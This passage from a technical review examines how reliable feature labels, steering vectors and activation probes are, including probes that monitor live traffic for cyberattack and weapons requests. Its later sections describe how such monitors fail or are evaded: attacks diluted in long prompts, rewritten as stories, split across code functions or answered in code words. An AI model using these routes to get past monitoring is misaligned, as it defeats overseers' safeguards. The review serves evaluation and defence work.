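They then varied one part of the procedure at a time, using four text collections, five random draws of ten examples from each feature's 100 strongest, two explainer models and three rewordings of each description. For every method, they calculated the *intraclass correlation*, a generalizability coefficient in which the features are the objects of measurement and the varied part of the procedure is the facet. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

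| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description had little effect on the scores except in fuzzing, but drawing new examples changed them so much that no method reached 0.4. All the draws came from the 100 strongest examples, so these figures don't include any variation that weaker activations might add.

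Averaging over several draws would make detection more reliable, as averaging over templates does for a concept direction. However, reaching a reliability coefficient of 0.80 would take about 19 draws in Pythia-160M and 53 in Apertus-8B. For simulation and purity, the coefficient for one draw is about zero, so there is no sign that averaging would help.

If the coefficient is low, researchers can't use a single score to identify which features have the best labels. The labels aren't necessarily wrong, though. If nearly all features had equally good labels, the variance between them would be small, and even modest noise would make the coefficient low.

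Which features score highest also depends on the examples drawn. Two sets of ten features picked at random from 250 share 0.4 features on average. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples, the ten highest-scoring features under simulation, detection and purity overlapped by about that much or less. Averages hid this variation. In Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four text collections.

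A feature can legitimately score well on one kind of text and badly on another, for example if it responds only to computer code. Such specialization can't easily explain the difference between the Pile and C4, since van der Ben and colleagues class both as general web text. The top-ten lists for simulation on these two collections overlapped 0.68 times as much as expected by chance.

The choice of examples also affects comparisons between SAE designs. In Pythia-160M, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and the SAE design for less than 7%. The published statistical model has no separate term for leftover noise, so the 59% may include some. Even so, researchers who compare two designs using one draw can't tell whether the better score comes from the design or the examples.

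Choosing features by their importance to the model instead of by their label scores can favor features that are specific to one training run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second SAE that differed only in its random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

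Delisle and Tan trace this to a single direction that accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance in activations. Each SAE reconstructs that direction from a different set of features, and removing any one of them does a lot of damage. In two Gemma 2 models, where the direction is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred. In the affected models, researchers who label only the most important features may be labeling features specific to one training run. Removing the dominant direction before training raised the share of top features that recurred to between 73% and 99.5%.

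### Do neurons mostly have one job?

In 2026, several researchers argued that a model's own MLP neurons are easier to interpret than the field had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. In October, Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He estimated that roughly 90% of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and he couldn't yet explain 2% to 4%.

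These figures come from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, and they depend on how many of the weak activations are counted. One neuron is strongly active on text about the Titanic and weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. The label "the Titanic" has low precision for this neuron if weak activations are included. A broader label such as "sea voyages and steam technology" would have higher precision, but the neuron might be inactive on most of the text that fits it. So a neuron can have one job in Cammarata's sense even if no short label has both high precision and high sensitivity.

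*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, gives a reason to concentrate on strong activations. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Weak activations therefore seem to matter little for explaining what the model does on ordinary text.

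This still doesn't justify relying on ten examples. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, the top 3% is 9,600 tokens, and ten passages contain at most 320 of them. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments to write their descriptions, which may cover more of this range.

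The share of activations that matters also differs between models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, notes that the sparsity figures come from one model and repeats the test on 23 open models. To keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, Gemma 3 models needed 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons on each token, compared with 7.8% for the model in the Goodfire study.

Random negatives appear in this research as well. A judge model that read a neuron's description could predict whether the neuron would be active on a passage "with 95% accuracy vs random text". Suppose the errors are spread evenly, so that the judge also wrongly picks 5% of random passages, and the neuron is active on one passage in a thousand (invented assumptions). Of the passages that the judge picked from ordinary text, only

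$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.9\%$$

would activate the neuron. If most of the 5% were missed activations instead of false alarms, the figure would be much higher, so accuracy alone doesn't settle the matter.

Tigges and colleagues have other evidence that their descriptions are informative. Texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were wrong. This shows that some text that fits a description activates the neuron, but it doesn't measure how often such text activates it.

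In research for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The texts that activate it seem unrelated, and the automated description of them doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

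That is a good answer to the claim that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, but it concerns outputs. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so its output can change only in size and sign. "Adds John" may be the right label for this neuron even if it is inactive on most texts where the next word is "John".

Labels can be tested more directly on text that someone else has classified. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons as detectors of harmful text by reading the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Labels based partly on the most activating passages can therefore identify useful detectors, though a team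 that already has labelled fraud requests would probably do better to train a classifier on them.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that how far the Goodfire results extend depends on the text used to produce them. It asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used and proposes tests on gibberish, system prompts, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Jailbreaks would matter most for a fraud alarm, because their writers have a reason to avoid anything that looks like a typical example of fraud.

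## Whether steering works outside its test format

Researchers often use steering to support a feature's label. If adding a "fraud" direction to a model's activations makes the model treat honest invoices as suspicious, the direction evidently affects behaviour and doesn't merely accompany fraud in the input. How strongly this supports the label depends on which prompts the researchers steer and how they score the result, and many studies use the same narrow format.

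### The two-answer test

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives a typical item. The prompt offers the model 100 dollars after a week as choice A or 10 dollars now as choice B. It ends with an open bracket, so the next token should be a letter. To build a vector for short-sightedness, Braun fills in each letter in turn, records the activation at that letter, and subtracts the mean activation for the patient answers from the mean for the short-sighted ones. Researchers call steering with such a vector *contrastive activation addition* (CAA).

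Test items have no letter filled in. Braun adds the vector at one layer and compares the model's logits, its raw scores for possible next tokens:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

Here $y^+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ is the other letter. The steering effect on an item is the change in $m$. If the model chooses only between the two letters, increasing $m$ from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the short-sighted answer from 50% to 73%.

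The test takes little compute and needs no judge to interpret the answer, but it measures only a single token. It doesn't measure what the model would write in free text, whether the effect persists through a long conversation or under another system prompt, or whether the steered model still writes and reasons well. Researchers also tend to report the average effect, which can hide items where steering shifted the answer in the wrong direction.

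### Averages that hide reversed items

Suppose the fraud team shows a model 100 requests and asks whether each is a request for help with fraud, with "yes" and "no" as choices A and B in random order. The team then adds its direction. On 50 items "yes" gains 2 logits relative to "no", and on the other 50 it loses 1 (invented numbers). The average effect of +0.5 is significant, with a standard error of 0.15, yet steering lowers "yes" on half the items. With 10,000 such items, the standard error would shrink to 0.015, but steering would still move half of them the wrong way.

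Suppose "yes" was choice B on all the items that improved and choice A on all the others. Steering then raised B relative to A by 2 logits in one half and by 1 in the other. On average, it raised B by 1.5 logits, three times as much as it raised "yes".

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found related patterns in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They built vectors for 40 datasets, most of which consisted of questions a language model had written about a trait or opinion. They steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector, and defined *steerability* as the slope of $m$ against strength. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the items.

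Tan and colleagues randomly assigned the letters A and B to the answers when building the vectors, so that no vector would simply represent a letter. The effect of steering still depended on which letter labelled the answer that matched the behaviour and, in some datasets, on whether that answer was "Yes" or "No". The favoured letter differed between datasets. These two factors explained much of the variation between items in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

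Tan and colleagues also applied vectors under prompts different from those used to build them, such as prompts in which the user told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. The datasets mostly kept their order of steerability, with a rank correlation between the old and new settings of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, although the effects were smaller on average. Some of this agreement may come from behaviours that steering hardly changed in either setting. Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. They point out that this is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

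### Changing the letters

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated an answer's letter from its meaning by keeping a steering vector fixed while changing which letter stood for which answer. Their main test items came from NormBank, which classes behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. When they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, and each vector contrasted two of these classes.

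With the original letters, steering shifted four models' preference between the two classes by an average of 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. When the researchers assigned the letters in the five other possible ways, the shift between the original letters was still 3.00 to 4.13, but the shift between the original meanings fell to between −0.97 and 2.18. Under two of the five assignments, steering moved the models away from the meaning it was supposed to favour. With other sets of symbols, a vector that had favoured C tended to favour Z or 3.

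Each letter always had the same meaning in the data used to build the vectors, so the vectors could hardly have separated the two. Assigning letters at random, as in the earlier study, would have removed that confound. The result also varied by task. In MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the effect followed the letters on average but the meaning in Qwen. In Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of people's judgements of everyday actions, it followed the meaning. The researchers steered at middle layers for Social Chemistry 101 and at about three quarters of the model's depth for NormBank. Since the letter effect appeared mainly in later layers, the choice of layer may explain some of the difference.

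### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

Braun looked for warning signs in the data used to build a vector. Braun ran the experiments in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 two-answer datasets, using 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 other items to test it. Steering counted as successful if the average change in $m$ was large and the share of reversed items was small.

Two properties predicted success. One was the average cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and the vector they produce. The other was how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the vector, relative to their spread:

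$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each group's projections onto the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

The answer format could also lower the agreement. As an invented example, suppose each activation difference is the sum of a behaviour part of length 1 and, at right angles to it, a letter part of length 2 that changes sign when the answer letters are swapped. If each letter marks the behaviour equally often, the letter parts cancel in the average and the vector points exactly along the behaviour part. Yet each difference has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ to that vector. The behaviour may therefore have a linear representation even when agreement is low.

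Researchers can compute both measures before steering, which makes them useful for rejecting weak vectors. The measures predict success in the two-answer test, but Braun didn't test whether they also predict it in free text.

### Steering free text

Tan and colleagues defended the two-answer test by citing earlier findings that its results generally match those from free text. Gao and colleagues checked this with published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. Three language models judged 918 written responses. For refusal and sycophancy, the two tests led to different conclusions.

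Steering tests that use free text are harder to set up. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that a written answer has no single obvious token at which to build the vector. Researchers can record the activation before the answer begins or at the last token, or average over the whole answer. They also need a judge, usually another language model, to score the answers.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that several later studies use. It takes 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features at each tested layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The steered model receives ordinary instructions and has to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. A judge model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, while a zero on any of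 them gives zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength using five instructions and tested it on five others.

The baseline was a prompt, written by another language model, asking for the concept. The benchmark separately tests how well each method detects a concept in existing text. The table shows average results for five methods. ReFT-r1 is a vector the researchers trained jointly for detection and steering.

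| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A vector can bring up the concept and still get a low steering score. Stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction with every method, and the harmonic mean penalises that heavily. Prompting is the right baseline for a company that wants to control a model, but losing to a prompt matters less when the question is what a direction represents, since developers train chat models to follow prompts.

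In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark understated how well SAEs perform because its feature labels were poor. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features then scored about as well as the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still below prompting.

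Part of that gain comes from the choice of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, probably because the new ones were simpler. The LoRA figure comes from the original concepts. But easier labels alone wouldn't explain why the gap between SAE features and prompting on the concept score mostly closed. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge had given zero to some texts that did contain the concept.

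Newer steering methods can match prompting on some tasks. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that varies the steering strength from token to token, imitating how a prompt changes the activations. The method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and on adopting a persona. Prompting is still better on IFEval, which has more complex instructions.

These scores can miss side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that, besides the concept itself, AxBench checks only instruction following and fluency. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that steering the tense and aspect of verbs sometimes changed the topic too, which none of its four main measures detected. Successfully steered text had a semantic similarity of 0.77 to the unsteered version in a translation task, but only 0.56 when the model could write any sentence. One different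 word can completely change the rest of a freely written sentence, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the vector had a stronger effect there.

### Good detectors that steer badly

In AxBench, the linear probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* examines this gap in three newer models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. It compares a whole family of directions:

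$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

$\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within a class, which helps detection. As $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ approaches the plain difference of means. The researchers compared steering effects at equal side effects, measured by how much the model's predictions changed on unrelated sentences.

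Steering for truthfulness was measured by how far it raised a true answer relative to the best false one on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and steering for sentiment by the odds of positive versus negative words. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The best probes classified better, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But steering truthfulness with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

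Suppose, for example, that one entry of the activation is higher when a statement is true and when it is longer, and a second entry rises only with length. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the effect of length. If true and false statements are equally long on average, the difference of means is nonzero only in the first entry. Adding the probe direction to an activation raises the first entry and lowers the second, so half of the push's squared magnitude goes into making the statement look shorter. If the answer depends only on the first entry, this push has $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, of the effect of an equally large push along the difference of means.

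A high AUROC for the fraud direction would therefore not show that it steers well, and a direction that steers well may be mediocre at detecting fraud.

### Long conversations

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests steering over 20 turns of conversation, using five AxBench concepts in Qwen3-8B. After the first instruction, each user message refers back to the conversation without naming its subject. The score is the share of replies that are fluent and on the concept. It fell from 36% to 10% for CAA, whose replies became repetitive, and from 91% to 71% for a system prompt. The paper's new method fell only from 93% to 80%.

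The researchers chose the settings for every steering method based on the first reply, so the experiment tests whether settings that suit one reply still suit the twentieth. CAA might have done better with a strength chosen for long conversations. Five concepts are also too few to show how often the new method would beat a prompt.

*DIAL* (2026) suggests that part of the decline comes from the training data. Its method steers at every token but was trained only on single replies. Over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation, it scored 0.65 points lower than on the same requests sent alone, and by the tenth turn its overall score was 0.75. When the researchers added earlier conversation turns before half the training requests, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

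### Many directions can move one output

Successful steering rules out a feature that correlates with the concept but doesn't influence the output. It doesn't single out one direction as the concept, which weakens Jørgensen and Hansen's suggestion that steering could confirm a feature's true label because it is a causal test and doesn't depend on the quirks of one dataset.

For small changes, steering by a vector $d$ with strength $\beta$ changes the output measure $m$ by about $\beta\,g^\top d$, where $g$ is the rate at which $m$ changes with each entry of the activation. Take any vector $u$ with $g^\top u = 0$. Then

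$$g^\top(d + u) = g^\top d$$

so $d + u$ has the same effect on $m$ as $d$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the vectors $u$ that meet this condition fill 4,095 dimensions. If $u$ is at right angles to $d$ and three times as long, the cosine similarity between $d$ and $d + u$ is only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. The two vectors will affect other outputs differently, but a test that scores two letters can't detect that. Every further independent output that the researchers measure removes one dimension from the set of alternatives, so free text is more informative than a pair of letters.

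Experiments support this. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically distinct vectors had equivalent effects on behaviour for five traits in two models, and that varying the prompts didn't reveal which one was right. Braun found that seven ways of writing the prompts used to build the vectors gave clearly different directions but similar performance. In the NormBank experiment, a component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length retained 96.3% of the letter effect, so the rest of the vector contributed little to it.

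The usual control, a random vector of the same length, is a weak comparison. In 4,096 dimensions, the projection of a random vector onto $g$ is typically 1/64 of its length, so nearly any direction related to the output will have a larger effect. The fraud team would learn more by comparing its direction with one built from blunt and polite honest requests. If both directions made the model equally suspicious, bluntness could explain the effect.

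### Effects that carry over

None of this matters to someone who needs a steering vector for a single fixed purpose. If a company's software always asks the model the same yes-or-no question about each request, the two-answer test resembles how the vector will be used, and the team only has to check for reversed items and side effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* likewise describes its result as a limit on what steering shows about representation, not on whether steering works.

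Steering effects carry over well to new items in the same format. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose a layer and strength for seven behaviours in four models, then tested those settings unchanged on new two-answer items. The rank correlation between effects on the old and new items was 0.945. The steering vectors also did much better than random vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels.

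Raj also set limits on how much a vector could lower accuracy on three general benchmarks. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the frozen settings both kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. The 37.5% figure overstates the damage, because a setting failed if its 95% confidence interval extended past the limit. If steering changed the result on 5% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, the interval would reach about 1.1 points below zero, and the setting would fail the 1-point limit even though accuracy had not fallen.

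Raj found that the effect of steering on sycophancy carried over to free text, the effect on refusal carried over partly, and the effect on hallucination did not carry over. Gao and colleagues, who used other vectors and settings, got a different result for sycophancy, so whether an effect carries over may depend on the particular vector, even for one behaviour.

Some vectors also work on new tasks. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines vectors that make a model more likely to acknowledge a hint in the prompt when it writes out its reasoning. Vectors from every dataset in the study worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In Gemma 3 12B, one of these vectors worked even though its direction was not similar to the others', which is further evidence that vectors can have the same effect without pointing the same way.

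*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* reports that steering reduced flipped answers in two-turn, free-text conversations. The model answered a factual question, the user objected in one of 20 wordings, and a judge model graded the second answer. The rate of flipped answers fell by about a quarter on questions that the researchers hadn't used to build the direction. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.2 to 8.3 percentage points. It covers questions that the model first answered correctly, as a claim about abandoning correct answers requires.

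A steering effect can also carry over to written answers but appear mainly on certain questions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* steered three models towards "unknown" while they answered factual questions. When a model gave only wrong answers and these varied from sample to sample, steering made it decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often. When it kept repeating the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. An overall average would therefore depend on how many questions of each kind the test included.

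Transfer between tasks also matters when researchers use a steering vector to monitor a model or its training data. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that some traits hardly appeared under steering, and that transfer depended on how naturally the trait fitted the new task. According to the paper, a vector may work well as a monitor on data similar to the examples used to build it but be unreliable on data from other settings.

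## From test sets to ordinary use

A company wants to run the fraud direction on everything its users type. Even if it has passed tests on new items, new templates and edited nuisances, the company still has to infer from those results how well the direction will perform on its own traffic. Validity theorists call this inference from test-like items to the domain of use *extrapolation*.

Adding items of the same kind can't supply it. Say the direction classifies a share $a$ of test-like items correctly and a share $b$ of ordinary messages. If the team uses its accuracy on $n$ test items as an estimate of $b$, the expected squared error is

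$$\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + (a-b)^2$$

Only the first term, the sampling error, shrinks as the test grows. With the invented values $a = 0.97$ and $b = 0.80$, enlarging the test from 80 items to 8,000 cuts the typical sampling error from 0.019 to 0.002, but the gap between $a$ and $b$ stays at 0.17.

Ordinary traffic includes the disguised requests and slow-building scams that the team's pairs leave out. It can also include a 200-page contract with a request for one dishonest clause, messages in Portuguese, and messages that ask for a recipe, a spreadsheet formula and a forged reference all at once. Nearly all messages are honest. When the company moves to a newer model, the direction will still be a vector in the old model's activation space.

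### When fraud is rare

The rarity of fraud matters even if the direction works as well on real messages as on test items. In an invented example, the direction catches 95% of fraudulent requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. The table compares a balanced test with ordinary traffic, where one request in 1,000 is fraudulent.

| | Balanced test | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud requests | 1,000 | 100 |
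| Honest requests | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Fraud requests flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Honest requests flagged | 10 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99% | 9% |

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are fraudulent, $s$ the share of those that the direction catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

A balanced test set has $\pi = 0.5$, which hides the problem. AUROC also hides it because it doesn't depend on $\pi$. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a 95% true positive rate with a 1% false positive rate corresponds to an AUROC of 0.998.

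The team could raise its threshold. Under the same bell curves, a threshold that catches 79% of fraud requests falsely flags about 0.08% of honest messages, so half of its flags are right. But that estimate depends on the highest-scoring honest messages, and a small test has almost none of them. If none of the 40 honest held-out sentences is flagged, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, the team would need to test about 3,000 honest messages with no false alarms.

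Whether 9% is too low depends on what happens to flagged messages. Refusing 999 honest customers to stop 95 fraudulent requests would be hard to defend. But the same direction is useful as a first filter, because reviewers could find 95 of the 100 fraudulent requests by reading 1,094 messages instead of 100,000.

### Truth probes on other datasets

Researchers often train a probe on one dataset and test it on another as a substitute for testing it in ordinary use. One such study found encouraging results for truth probes. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, mishajw (2024) trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, covering every combination of eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each one on every dataset. The measure was *recovered accuracy*, a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset.

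From layer 13 of 40 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best probe, a difference of means built from questions about the topic of a text, recovered 92.8% on average. On a set of common misconceptions, most of the probes above 80% also did better than a measure of how likely each statement was, so they weren't only picking out plausible text.

That is substantial transfer between tasks with little in common, but recovering 80% of the best probe's accuracy is a lenient standard. On a two-choice dataset where the best probe gets 95% right, 76% accuracy is enough to pass, and random guessing, at 50% accuracy, already recovers 53% of the best probe's accuracy.

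The format of the questions also mattered. When mishajw grouped the datasets by how well probes transferred between them, they fell into three clusters that matched the three papers they came from, each with its own prompt layout. Probes trained on the cleanest items, such as "The city of Paris is in France", mostly transferred worse than probes trained on messier questions. Linear discriminant analysis beat the difference of means on the dataset it was trained on but did worse on the others, so a researcher choosing between the two methods by accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset would have picked the one that transferred worse.

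Later work has tested harder changes to the prompts. The lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues examined did worse than chance when both answers followed the same character's prompt. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the questions the same and changed the conversation before them.

Researchers fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B to yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the true answer. A three-turn exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day" reversed the direction, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data, and the new direction no longer reversed on opposite day. Next they replayed two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it praises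 chakras and finally calls itself a god. The direction still ranked general science facts correctly, but it reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation.

The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The direction may therefore have followed what the model would assert in its current role. When a script had two copies of the model argue about consciousness, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Someone studying role-play might call that a success, but a lie detector based on the direction would fail exactly when the model had started to assert falsehoods.

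Stories that were plainly science fiction changed the scores far less than the conversations did, and the scores changed little in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, which they chose partly for being extreme, so their results show that the scores can reverse but not how often users would cause this.

### Probes built for deployed systems

Two AI companies have published tests of probes designed to run on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on nine kinds of input, including ordinary requests, harmless questions about security, attacks spread over several turns, and attacks in or next to computer code. The long harmless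 prompts in the tests averaged over 900,000 tokens.

The table gives error rates for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that Kramár and colleagues prompted to do the same job.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
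| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe scores every token and takes the average, so a short attack barely changes the score of a long prompt. In a made-up example, 100 tokens of an attack score +10 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as important, but this wasn't enough to solve the problem.

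Using only the highest-scoring tokens removes the dilution but causes false alarms. A prompt with 900,000 tokens has 900,000 chances for a harmless token to score high by accident, just as searching 32 layers makes a chance result more likely. The version that worked averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single stray token can't trigger a false alarm. Training on long prompts worked about as well but required 22 times the resources.

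The plain attention probe missed seven out of eight long attacks, but a test on familiar data would not have revealed this failure. When Kramár and colleagues tried the same designs on public datasets whose training and test items came from the same source, that probe was among the best, with a median AUROC of about 0.98.

After the repair, the best-window probe still missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story, and it raised false alarms on 6.7% of short harmless security questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% of the story attacks, so some of the difficulty comes from the task itself rather than from reading activations. None of the nine test sets isolates a change of language.

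Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose the threshold. The best-window probe then flagged 0.7% of short ordinary requests, a set that includes real user traffic. If, hypothetically, one request in 1,000 were an attack and all the attacks were short, about 12% of the probe's flags would be correct. Letting the probe decide clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of error are wide. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

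Anthropic reports figures from live traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

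An earlier system checked questions and answers separately, and attackers found ways around it. Some split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model answer in code words that looked harmless without the question. Checking the question and answer together made both tricks harder. In 1,736 hours of paid attempts to break the newest system, attackers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions.

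In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe passed 5.5% of the traffic to the second model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. This is good evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because even if every flag had been wrong, the system would have flagged only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. If the fraud team could cut its false-alarm rate to 0.05% and still catch 95% of fraud requests, about two thirds of its flags would be right instead of 9%.

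But Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flags were right. The system would flag about 50 of every 100,000 exchanges. If 40 of those were real attempts to get help with a weapon, about 80% of the flags would be right, but if only one was, about 2% would be.

Each new model also needs a new check. Their earlier experiments used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, and the December trial used one on Sonnet 4.5. The amount of acceptable error can also change. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin for its cybersecurity classifiers because the new model is more capable, and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless uses.

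### Explanations tested on natural prompts

A feature label can also be part of an explanation. For example, someone might say that the model refused a request because it took an invoice to be fake. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test explanations by checking their predictions. If an explanation is right, changing the supposed cause should change the behaviour.

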